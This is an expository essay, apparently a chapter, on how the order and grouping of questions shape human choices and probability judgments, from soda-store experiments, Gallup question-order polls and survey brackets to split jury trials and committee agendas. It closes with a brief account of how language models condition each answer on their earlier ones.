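Hauser called for experiments that would test his theorems about agendas by forcing people to choose between groups first. Kahn, Moore and Glazer (1987) ran such experiments in *Experiments in Constrained Choice*. In one case, which Bown (2006) describes in *The lure of choice*, people preferred a store that sold two kinds of soda to a store that sold only one.

Preference-tree models predict that a soda chosen 40% of the time in a direct choice among three will still be chosen 40% of the time when it is alone in one store and its two rivals are in another, provided that the stores match the way buyers group the sodas. In *The Influence of External Constraints on Brand Choice*, Glazer, Kahn and Moore (1991) report that earlier experiments contradicted such models. They attribute the deviations to a bias against lone alternatives and propose a correction to the models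 that improves their predictions.

A shopper may reasonably prefer the store with two sodas because she may not know which one she will want when she gets there, just as Hauser's traveler may want to postpone choosing a destination. Bown looked for cases where such a preference is harder to defend, in ten experiments with 2,426 participants. In the early experiments, people first chose between a single option and a pair of options, one good and one inferior. If they chose the pair, they then picked one option from it. People took the same good option more often when it was paired with an inferior one than when it was offered alone. Bown calls this the lure of choice and describes it as moderate but robust. It violates coherence, since adding an option that people don't want shouldn't make them more likely to choose the option it is paired with.

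Other evidence suggests the opposite, that an item is chosen more often when it stands alone. Bown describes a study by Brenner, Rottenstreich and Sood (1999) in which people chose between a single item, such as a seafood restaurant, and their pick of three others, such as Mexican, Italian and Thai restaurants. If grouping had no effect, the percentages of people who chose each of the four items when it stood alone would add up to 100%. In seven of nine such sets, they added up to between 105% and 125%. Brenner and colleagues argue that people compare the members of a group with one another, and that the disadvantages they notice weigh more than the advantages.

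Bown found that explanations based on contrast did not account for the lure of choice. This counts against reconciling the two results by saying that an option looks better beside an inferior one, while its faults show beside three serious rivals. In both sets of experiments, people departed from the rule that a group's appeal is the sum of its members' chances, but they did so in different directions. A designer who puts one option by itself therefore can't yet predict whether that will help or hurt it.

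## Experiments on people judging facts and likelihoods in parts

Judgments about facts can be checked, unlike a shopper's choice of soda, and probability theory provides a standard for judgments of likelihood. By that standard, a juror who hears a damaging witness and then an alibi should end up with the same belief as one who hears the alibi first, provided the order gives no information about the case.

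### The belief-adjustment model

In *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item of evidence:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the belief after item k, from 0 to 1, s(xₖ) is how strong the item seems, R is the reference point for judging it, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat each item as counting for or against a hypothesis, R is 0 and s(xₖ) runs from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on the belief before the item, and is αSₖ₋₁ for an unfavorable item and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for a favorable one, where α and β measure the person's sensitivity to each kind. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, since an unfavorable item lowers a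 strong belief more than a weak one.

Suppose a juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.50, the witness has a strength of +0.6 and the alibi −0.6, and α and β are both 1. If the witness comes first, the belief rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80, and the alibi then lowers it to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32.

| Order | Start | After first item | After second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness, then alibi | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
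| Alibi, then witness | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The later item has more influence in both orders, a pattern psychologists call recency. A juror who followed probability theory and found the two items equally strong would return to 0.50 in either order. When α and β are 1, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by the product of the two strengths, here 0.36, whatever the starting belief. The formula predicts no order effect when both items favor the same side, because each favorable item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to certainty. For example, two favorable items with strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 take the juror from 0.50 to 0.84 in either order.

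These calculations assume that the juror updates after every item. If she answers only once, at the end, in the model she forms a single impression of all the evidence and makes one adjustment. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy in this case (the first item has the most influence) if the items are few and simple. When items are complicated, people can't hold them all in mind, so they update after each one even if nobody asks for a running answer, and recency returns. In very long series the model predicts primacy under both procedures, because people respond less and less to new items.

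*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the prediction for mixed evidence. Recency was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the product rule implies, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. The model has done less well in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a meta-analysis of intelligence work and other settings. That paper reports that its results undermine key assumptions of the model, and that the amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably all influence order effects.

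### Only some people are swayed by order

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested the effect of order using two decks of cards, one mostly blue and one mostly orange. A wheel spin selected a deck, and participants drew four cards from it, replacing each card before the next draw. After every draw, they stated the chance that each deck was the one selected. In the version with weaker evidence, six of the ten cards in each deck were the majority color. Participants saw sequences with one conflicting card in different positions.

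After three cards, the average belief in the favored deck was 9 percentage points lower when the conflicting card came last than when it came earlier. The averages for the first and second positions differed by only 0.2 points. The belief-adjustment formula does not fit this pattern. With a strength of 0.3 for both kinds of card, it would produce the 9-point gap but also predict a gap of about 6 points between the first and second positions.

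The average also hides a difference between two groups of participants. Between a quarter and a third overreacted to a conflicting final card. Their beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when that card came last, and they often ended up favoring the wrong deck. Order had almost no effect on the other participants, and the averages for the whole group were close to the correct probabilities.

Sarnoff also compared each step with a separate task in which the same person started from a stated probability and saw one card. For example, the answer of someone who had reached 70% after three cards and then saw a fourth could be compared with her answer when the wheel set the starting probability at 70%. The belief-adjustment formula and probability theory both imply that the next card should have the same effect in both cases. But when the fourth card agreed with the majority, beliefs ended 6.9 points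 higher in the sequence than in the matched task, and 13.6 points higher with stronger evidence. Sarnoff suggests that people were considering the whole run of cards, which stayed on the screen, instead of updating their last answer. If so, giving someone a probability from an earlier stage is not equivalent to letting her work through that stage herself.

### When answering one question changes the next answer

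Giving an answer may also change a person's later answers, even if she learns nothing in between. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. But early and late verdicts can agree simply because a juror finds the same side convincing throughout. A better test compares the final answers of people who gave an early answer with those of people who saw the same material but gave no early answer.

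*Sometimes it does hurt to ask* (White, Pothos and Busemeyer, 2014) used this design with pairs of images, one appealing and one unappealing. Participants always rated the second image but rated the first only some of the time. Rating an appealing image made the unappealing one after it seem worse, and rating an unappealing image made the appealing one after it seem better. The researchers call this the evaluation bias.

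White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, looked for the same bias in four workplace surveys with 868 respondents. Each person thought about the general state of their organization and then rated their unit's strategy from 1 to 7. They did this twice, with 88 other questions in between, and rated the organization itself on only one of the two occasions. In the first survey, the results were:

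| Group | People | Strategy rating after rating the organization | Strategy rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated organization above strategy | 41 | 4.46 | 5.15 |
| Rated organization below strategy | 97 | 5.91 | 5.35 |
| Rated both the same | 102 | 5.53 | 5.65 |

The differences in the first two rows are 0.69 and 0.55 standard deviations, which are moderate effects, and the other three surveys showed the same pattern. However, the way White and colleagues formed the groups could produce this pattern without any bias. They put people in the first group because their strategy rating was low when they rated both. Some of those people will have given an unusually low rating by chance, and their other strategy rating will tend to be higher. The reverse is true of the second group. Averaged over all 240 people, the strategy rating was about 5.5 with the earlier question and 5.4 without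 it.

White and colleagues argue that the grouping does not determine the direction of the result. That would be true if people's ratings contained no random variation, but survey ratings always contain some. The image experiments are better evidence because the researchers established in advance which images were appealing.

### Quantum and classical explanations

In the simplest Bayesian account, stating a belief does not change it. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investor whose client asks her for a prediction. Making the prediction gives her no new information, so her beliefs should stay the same. Some psychologists instead use the probability rules of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. In their models, answering a question changes the person's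 state of mind.

The model for the evaluation bias represents a person's state of mind as an arrow, with "positive" and "negative" as two directions at right angles. The chance of a positive answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the positive direction. Suppose an appealing image leaves the arrow 20° from positive, which gives an 88% chance of a positive rating. An unappealing image then turns the arrow by 60°. If the person did not rate the first image, the arrow passes through the positive direction and stops 40° beyond it, so the chance of rating the second image positively is 59%. If the person rated the first image positively, that rating moved the arrow to the positive direction before the turn, so it stops 60° away and the chance is 25%.

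The predicted direction of the bias depends on White and colleagues' assumption that the arrow turns through the more likely answer. If it instead turned away from the positive direction from the start, then without the first rating it would stop 80° from that direction, where the chance of a positive answer is 3%. Rating the first image would then make the second seem better, not worse.

They also fitted the belief-adjustment model to the surveys, treating two ratings as step-by-step answers and one rating as a single answer given at the end. Among people who rated the organization higher, the belief-adjustment model scored 66 and the quantum model scored 85, on a measure where lower is better. Among people who rated it lower, the belief-adjustment model scored 135 and the quantum model 129. These results don't favor either explanation, and both fits used groups with the selection problem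 described above.

Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) directly compared Markov and quantum models in *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*. People watched evidence accumulate, rated a probability, watched more evidence and gave a second rating. The first rating affects the second in the quantum model but not in the Markov model, a classical model in which a person has a definite belief at every moment. The researchers concluded that an accurate account needs features of both.

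A classical account can also allow answering to have an effect if the question prompts someone to think of reasons she had not considered, because those reasons are new information. Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest quantum models handle memory poorly. In these models, answering a second question can disturb the answer to the first, so a person asked the first question again might contradict what she said moments earlier. Their newer models add a record of past answers to prevent this.

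### Holding on to a first, partial model

An early answer can also persist when new facts should overturn it. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) asked 784 people to work out what made business projects succeed. A table listed 40 past projects, each with a color, a playing-card suit and an outcome. Half the participants first saw only the colors and outcomes, and the other half only the suits and outcomes. Everyone then saw the complete table.

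Suit raised a project's chance of success from 20% to 80%, whatever the project's color. Projects of one color still succeeded 65% of the time and projects of the other 35%, because three-quarters of the projects with the better color also had the better suit. People who saw color first could therefore reasonably conclude that it was useful, but had to give up that conclusion once they learned about suit.

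Even with the full table available, many participants in both groups wrongly said that color mattered. The mistake was more common among those who had started with color (79%) than among those who had started with suit (69%). Those who had started with color also estimated that it had a larger effect on the chance of success, 7.3 percentage points compared with 4.7. The starting variable had no significant effect on judgments about suit, whose influence both groups put at roughly 30 points, half its true size. It also had no statistically significant effect on how much people would pay for one project over another.

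The first variable had a lasting influence only among people who spent relatively little time on the second stage. This fits the explanation that they defaulted to their earlier answer instead of studying the full table. But participants chose how long to spend, so those who hurried may have differed in other ways. Randomly assigning some participants to spend longer would test whether the extra time removes the effect.

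### Cutting an event into pieces

The way a question divides up the possibilities can change a probability even when no answer comes before it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. They wrote the judged probability of A rather than B as

P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. A description that lists the parts of an event receives at least as much support as one that names only the whole, because the list reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. If "natural causes" of death has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, the judged probability of natural causes is 60%. If listing heart disease, cancer and other natural causes raises their combined support to 8, the probability becomes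 8/12, or 67%.

In one experiment, Stanford students judged the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Those who judged the whole category gave an average of 58%. Those who judged its parts gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Dividing unnatural causes into parts likewise raised their total from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so dividing the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

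Doctors' probability estimates can also add up to more than 100%. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians the same patient's history and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in the hospital, 26% for leaving the hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living one to ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen.

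The problem persists even when people's answers must add up to 100%. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with a final branch for all other problems. When the diagram was complete, people gave that branch about 8%. The experimenters then deleted several of the named causes, which should have raised the last branch to about 47%, but people gave it only 14%. They mostly spread the deleted causes' probability over the causes still shown.

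Forgetting can't fully explain such results. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found partition effects with numerical ranges as well, where nobody needs reminding that the numbers between two limits exist. They proposed that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. A simple version of this idea is

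judged probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × considered belief

where n is the number of categories and λ is the pull toward equal shares. Suppose a manager's considered belief is that a project has a 20% chance of running late, and λ is 0.4. If the categories are "late" and "on time", she gives "late" 32%. If the form divides "on time" into four periods, she gives "late" 20%. If it instead divides "late" into four periods and leaves "on time" whole, the four parts of "late" add up to 44%.

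Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but decision analysts still showed it. Dividing an event can also lower its judged probability instead of raising it. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues showed that listing unusual examples of a category can make it seem less likely than naming the category alone, probably because people concentrate on the weak examples.

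### When splitting an estimate helps

J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon gave early experimental evidence for splitting questions into parts in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). They randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how much Polaroid film Americans used in a year. The other group estimated the components of each answer, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

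In an experiment published in 1988, the psychologist Donald MacGregor, with Lichtenstein and Slovic, varied how much help people got in splitting a problem. Accuracy generally improved as the instructions supplied more structure. The most detailed version gave people the components and the steps for combining them. This is evidence that following a good decomposition improves accuracy, but not that inventing one's own does.

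MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a problem into parts helps mainly when the quantity being estimated is very large and uncertain. They first reanalyzed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Splitting improved accuracy on the nine that involved such quantities but not on the other six. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Splitting again helped with very large, uncertain quantities, but it often made the other estimates worse.

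The benefit of splitting a question into parts depends on how uncertain the direct guess is, as the arithmetic of combined errors implies. An organizer can roughly gauge that uncertainty by first asking people to give a plausible range for the direct guess.

### Separate scores before a final judgment

Employers have the most experience with splitting judgments about people. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression. In a structured one, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on set scales. In a review of the evidence, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the average correlation between interview scores and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Separate scores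 can't explain the whole difference, because structured interviews also ask better and more consistent questions.

In the 1950s, Daniel Kahneman designed an interview for the Israeli army that split the assessment of recruits into parts, as he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits, such as responsibility and sociability, and scored each trait before going on to the next, to prevent a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every score. The interviewers disliked suppressing their intuition, so Kahneman let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving an overall score. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive score did just as well as the sum.

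Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony extended this approach to business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their mediating assessments protocol has three main parts:

- Before studying an option, the decision-makers list the few assessments that should determine the choice. For an acquisition, these might include the target's finances, its technology and how well the two companies' cultures would fit.
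- Analysts make each assessment as independently of the others as possible, from the facts relevant to it, and score it on a defined scale.
- The board discusses the assessments one at a time and makes an overall judgment only after it has seen all the scores.

Under the protocol, people thus collect evidence in parts but combine it by making one overall judgment. In the later book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein add that board members should score each assessment privately, discuss it and then score it again.

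Researchers have tested several of these elements separately. Structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, and Arkes and colleagues found that splitting up ratings of conference talks usually increased agreement between raters. The evidence on ending with an intuitive judgment is less favorable than the army's experience suggests. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Nathan Kuncel and colleagues compared formulas with experts' overall judgments based on the same information about job candidates. The formulas' results correlated 0.44 with job performance on average, and the experts' judgments 0.28. The comparison did not test whether experts do better when they delay the overall judgment until they have scored every part.

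Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony based their recommendation of the full protocol mainly on the interview research, not on a controlled trial of boards using it. They keep an intuitive judgment at the end partly because a formula with preset weights may miss something peculiar to a single acquisition. A company that makes one such purchase can't find out what it would have decided without the protocol, but a lender or venture capital firm could test the protocol by randomly assigning some of its many applications to it and comparing how the resulting investments turned out.

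## Surveys, courts and committees: sequences used in earnest

A polling organization can measure the effect of question order by asking a random half of its respondents two questions in one order and asking the other half the same questions in reverse. Any difference between the halves that is too large to be chance comes from the order. Courts and committees also decide questions in sequence, often with more at stake, but the effect of order on their decisions is seldom as easy to isolate.

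### Two questions about honesty

In September 1997 Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Half of them heard the question about Clinton first. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the share who said yes:

| | Question came first | Question came second |
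|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question asked and by 3 points in answers to the second, and no outside fact determines which lead is right.

Other pairs of questions behave differently. In a 1995 poll about two Republican leaders, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, Dole's lead was wider in answers to the second question than in answers to the first. A 1996 poll asked how many white people dislike black people, and how many black people dislike white people. The share answering "many" or "almost all" was 10 to 12 points higher for whichever question came second. A 1999 poll asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, and support for each was 12 to 13 points lower when he was asked about second. Pollsters therefore can't correct for order with a single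 rule.

Pollsters usually deal with question-order effects by randomizing the order. This lets them measure the effect and average over it, but the average combines answers given under different orders and need not be closer to what people really think.

### The QQ equality

Although the direction of the effect varies, Wang and Busemeyer predicted a regularity in it, which they call the QQ (quantum question) equality. For two yes/no questions, A and B, the chance that a person gives different answers to them should be the same in both orders:

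P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

In the Gallup poll, 879 people answered yes or no to both questions:

| Who is honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 219 | 243 |
| Only Gore | 79 | 86 |
| Only Clinton | 20 | 11 |
| Neither | 129 | 92 |
| Total | 447 | 432 |

When Clinton came first, 99 of 447 people (22.1%) gave different answers about the two men. When Gore came first, 97 of 432 (22.5%) did. The order changed how many people trusted both men (49% with Clinton first, 56% with Gore first) and how many trusted neither (29% and 21%), but it hardly changed how many distinguished between them.

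In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup. The results strongly supported the equality, which implies that if one question order produces more "A yes, B no" answers, it must produce correspondingly fewer "A no, B yes" answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 between these two differences across the 70 surveys, where a perfect fit would give −1.

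The baseball poll violated the equality. People gave different answers about the two players 34% of the time when Rose came first and 19% when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer had reason to expect this. The equality applies only if nothing but the earlier answer changes between the two questions, and the interviewers described each player's offence just before asking about him.

### What the equality shows about mechanism

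The prediction came from the quantum models of judgment described earlier, in which answering a question turns the arrow that represents a person's state of mind. In these models, the equality holds for any starting position of the arrow and any angle between the questions, so the researchers had no parameters to adjust after seeing the data. Bayesian and Markov models do not generally imply it. Some papers, including *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, still treat the equality as a signature of quantum-like judgment.

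A much simpler process can produce the same result, however. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, considers people who repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If a and b are the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first, the chance of two different answers is

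(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

Swapping a and b changes nothing, so the equality holds exactly. The order still matters, because repetition pulls the second rating toward the first. To match the rate of different answers in the Gallup poll, about 54% of people would have to repeat their first answer. That would move each politician's rating by about 12 points when he is rated second. Among the 879 people in the table, Gore's rating fell by 9 points and Clinton's rose by 5, so this version predicts shifts in the right directions, but they are too large.

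Wang and colleagues had already rejected a simple repetition model for a similar reason. It predicts larger order effects when the ratings the two questions get when asked first are further apart, but they found almost no such relationship. In response, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* presents a broader class of repetition models that fit the data about as well as the quantum model does. Costello and Watts, in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (2018), offer another explanation, in which people follow ordinary probability theory with random noise and the first question primes the second.

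The simplest quantum model also fails a different test on the same poll. If each answer corresponds to a single direction of the arrow, people should be equally likely to switch answers after a yes and after a no. When the Clinton question came first, 8% of those who called him honest then said Gore was not, but 38% of those who called Clinton dishonest then said Gore was honest. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) points out that the Clinton-Gore data and the baseball data both strongly violate an equation equivalent to this requirement, which should hold even when interviewers supply background information. Quantum models with more dimensions can avoid the problem, but they are harder to refute.

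The equality therefore constrains theories of order effects, but it doesn't identify the process behind them. It also can't be used to test whether order matters, since the Gallup poll satisfies it almost perfectly even though individual ratings differ by 7 or 8 points between question orders.

### Finding an amount by yes/no steps

Many people can't or won't say how much they have in savings, so survey designers often ask a series of yes-or-no questions instead, a method called unfolding brackets. The interviewer might first ask whether the amount is at least $5,000, then move to a higher threshold after a yes or a lower one after a no, until the answers narrow the amount to a range.

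Hurd, McFadden and colleagues (1998), in *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly*, tested whether the first threshold affects the result. In a 1995 wave of a large American survey of old people, they randomly assigned 4,855 respondents to different starting thresholds. Everyone could end in the same final ranges, so only the path differed. The spending medians below come from people who went straight to yes/no questions, and the savings medians come from people who said they had savings.

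| First threshold | Median monthly spending | Median savings (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $895 | |
| $1,000 | $1,146 | $11,800 |
| $2,000 | $1,415 | $12,500 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 | $11,600 |
| $10,000 | | $19,100 |
| $20,000 | | $19,800 |
| $50,000 | | $24,700 |
| $200,000 | | $19,500 |

Raising the first threshold from $500 to $5,000 increased estimated spending by 63%. For savings, the three lowest starting points gave similar estimates. The higher ones gave much larger estimates, but $200,000 had less effect than $50,000. In a comment published with the study, the economist James Smith suggests that people may not take a very high first figure seriously.

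Hurd and colleagues explain much of the effect with a model in which people compare each threshold with their own belief but sometimes get the comparison wrong. Suppose a woman spends $1,200 a month and has a 10% chance of answering any question wrongly. If the interviewer starts at $5,000, one mistaken yes puts her in the top range. If the interviewer starts at $500 and works upward, she reaches the top range only by mistakenly saying yes to both $2,000 and $5,000, which has a 1% chance, but a single mistaken no at $500 puts her in the bottom range. The procedure never returns to a question, so later answers can't correct an early error. For spending, the researchers estimated that errors were largest at the first threshold and shrank at later ones.

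People who are sure of the amount should be less affected by the starting point. Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, studied questions about house values put to 7,387 people in another American survey, with random starting points of $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000. In each couple, the spouse who knew more about the finances had stated a value earlier in the interview. The starting point had no consistent effect on these respondents. For the other spouses, raising it from $100,000 to $150,000 increased the estimated median from about $92,000 to $100,000. Because knowledge of the finances wasn't randomized, the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing more from that of having already stated a value.

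Brackets are useful because more people answer them. In the 1995 experiment, 64% of people gave a usable figure when the interviewer asked for the amount they spent each month. Among those asked about thresholds from the start, 98% answered the first question and 94% finished the series. People who refuse to give a figure may differ from those who agree, so leaving them out can also bias a survey.

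Brackets may even have made the spending estimates more accurate. The median was $1,000 when people named their own figure and $1,129 when they answered threshold questions. A separate and much more detailed survey of spending found a median of $1,224 for households of this age. Hurd and colleagues conclude that people tend to underestimate their spending and that the thresholds partly offset this. But the improvement depends on the starting point, since starting at $2,000 or $5,000 gave medians well above $1,224.

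Smith thinks savings accounts and spending are probably worst cases because the questions were vague. One question, for example, had to cover everything a household spent in a month. He expects smaller effects for income or house values. He and the researchers both recommend varying the first threshold at random, so that analysts can estimate its influence and correct for it. Hurd and colleagues open their chapter with Kahneman's 1993 remark that "collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent."

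### What people would pay for a public good

Economists use similar questions to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean river. They ask whether a person would pay a certain amount to protect it, then follow a yes with a higher amount or a no with a lower one. A person can end in the $20 to $40 range by saying yes to $20 and then no to $40, or no to $40 and then yes to $20. If the starting amount had no influence, groups randomly assigned to start at $20 or $40 would end in that range equally often. Hurd, Daniel McFadden and colleagues report that McFadden applied this test to a two-step survey about natural resources in 1994 and found that the starting amount distorted the answers.

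Dropping the second step doesn't solve the problem. In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) found that a single yes/no question produced higher average values than asking people to name an amount. The same happened with factual quantities, which suggests the cause is not specific to public goods.

The usual argument for yes/no questions is that they resemble a decision people already know how to make. In 1993 a panel of economists advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, recommended asking people how they would vote on a program at a stated cost. The choice of format has legal consequences because such surveys can help set damages for environmental harm. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that even the random assignment of amounts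 to questionnaires can affect the resulting value.

### Splitting a trial

Courts also use sequences. In an American civil case over a toxic chemical, the jury may have to decide whether the chemical can cause the illness, whether the company is legally responsible, and how much it should pay. Under the federal rules, a judge may order separate trials of such issues for convenience, to avoid prejudice, or to save time and money. If the plaintiffs lose on an issue their claim requires, the case ends there.

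In *An Experimental Investigation of Procedural Issues in Complex Tort Trials*, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens (1990) tested the effect with mock juries in a simulated case of this kind. Some juries heard all the evidence together, and others heard it issue by issue. Plaintiffs won less often in the split trials, but when they won, the juries awarded them more money.

The finding on verdicts is stronger than the finding on damages. Every jury gave a verdict, so random assignment makes the verdicts comparable. But only juries that found against the company set damages, and splitting the trial changed which juries those were. If splitting mainly led juries that would have awarded small sums to find for the company instead, the average award would rise even if no jury became more generous.

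The lower success rate also may not be path dependence in the strict sense, because the jurors did not all hear the same facts. A jury that considers causation alone may not yet have heard how badly the plaintiffs suffered or how carelessly the company behaved. Defenders of split trials see this as an advantage, since the severity of an illness doesn't show whether a particular chemical caused it. Critics reply that the jury judges an abstract scientific question without the human context of the case. The experiment can't settle this dispute, because a simulated trial has no independently known right verdict.

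The other main argument for splitting trials is that it saves time. Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan (1963), in *Split Trials and Time Saving*, examined personal injury trials in the federal court in Chicago and estimated that separating liability from damages saved about 20% of trial time. This happens because a trial on damages is unnecessary if the defendant wins on liability, and the parties often settle if the plaintiff wins. But judges chose which trials to split, so these records are weaker evidence of how splitting affects verdicts than an experiment would be.

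### One jury, several questions

A court can also hold a single trial and split only the verdict. In a special verdict, the jury answers a written question on each disputed fact, and the judge applies the law to the answers. An appeal court can then see what the jury found on each point, so an error on one need not invalidate the whole verdict.

The rule for combining votes matters when a jury need not be unanimous. In California, nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case, and the same nine need not agree on every question. Suppose a fraud claim succeeds only if a statement was false, the defendant knew it, the plaintiff reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. If a different group of three jurors dissents on each question, the jury answers yes to all four by nine votes to three. Yet every juror has rejected one part of the claim, so none would have found for the plaintiff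 if asked about the claim as a whole. This is a more extreme case of the doctrinal paradox than the three-judge court.

Wisconsin avoids this result by requiring the same five-sixths of the jurors to agree on every question needed for a claim, though this may make juries deadlock more often. The arithmetic shows what each rule permits but doesn't measure how often real jurors divide this way.

There is still limited evidence on how the order of a trial affects a single juror. In *Thinking Quantum* (2019), Jaeger and Trueblood argue that legal scholars have paid too little attention to sequence, and they use quantum models to derive eight predictions about jurors, witness lineups, policing and other subjects. These are hypotheses to test, and the rival explanations of the Gallup poll are some reason to test them against simpler models too.

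### The flying club's agenda

Committees often have no practical way to compare every option at once. A club buying seven airplanes, with four models available, has 120 possible fleets. Its members might naturally ask first how many planes to buy, or whether they should all be the same model, and settle the details later.

*Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977) describes how Michael Levine and the economist Charles Plott used a sequence of questions to influence a real decision. A large flying club was about to vote on the size and makeup of its fleet, with several hundred thousand dollars at stake. Levine and Plott designed an agenda to steer the club toward the fleet they preferred, and the club chose that fleet. Information they collected about members' preferences suggested that the club would have chosen a different fleet under other agendas.

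In a simplified example with five club members, two want only small planes, two want only large ones, and one wants a mixture. The first four all rank the mixed fleet second, and the fifth prefers small planes to large. The mixed fleet would therefore beat either alternative by three votes to two. But if the club first votes on whether all the planes should be the same size, the four members who want a single size vote yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet. Small planes then beat large ones by three votes to two.

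If the first question is instead whether all the planes should be large, the club votes no by three to two, and the mixed fleet then beats the small planes. So the order of the questions can defeat a compromise even when the majority's preferences don't form a Condorcet cycle. This happens here because members judge a group of options by the best one in it. If they voted to avoid their worst outcome, the first agenda wouldn't defeat the mixed fleet, because all five would choose it at the opening vote.

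The real club met only once, and nobody assigned agendas at random, so its choice could have had other causes. Plott and Levine followed it with laboratory committees, described in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They set participants' preferences by paying them according to which option won, and they varied the agenda. The committees usually chose the option that the agenda was designed to produce. Plott and Levine designed the agendas using a model in which some voters choose the group of options that contains their favorite, some choose the group without their worst option, and some choose the group with the best average.

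This kind of influence is weaker when voters can see where each vote leads. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Catherine Eckel and Charles Holt (1989) found that participants at first voted for whatever they liked best at each stage. Some learned to look ahead, but only after repeated meetings with the same agenda and preferences, which a club that buys a fleet once in many years does not have.

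## Language models answering one question after another

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each new token on all the text before it. In a conversation, that text includes the model's own earlier answers. If a chatbot has said that a contract is valid and the user then asks whether the defendant broke it, the first answer is part of the input for the second. The chatbot can contradict its first answer later, but that answer stays in the input.

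In symbols, a standard model gives a text x₁, …, x_L the probability

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

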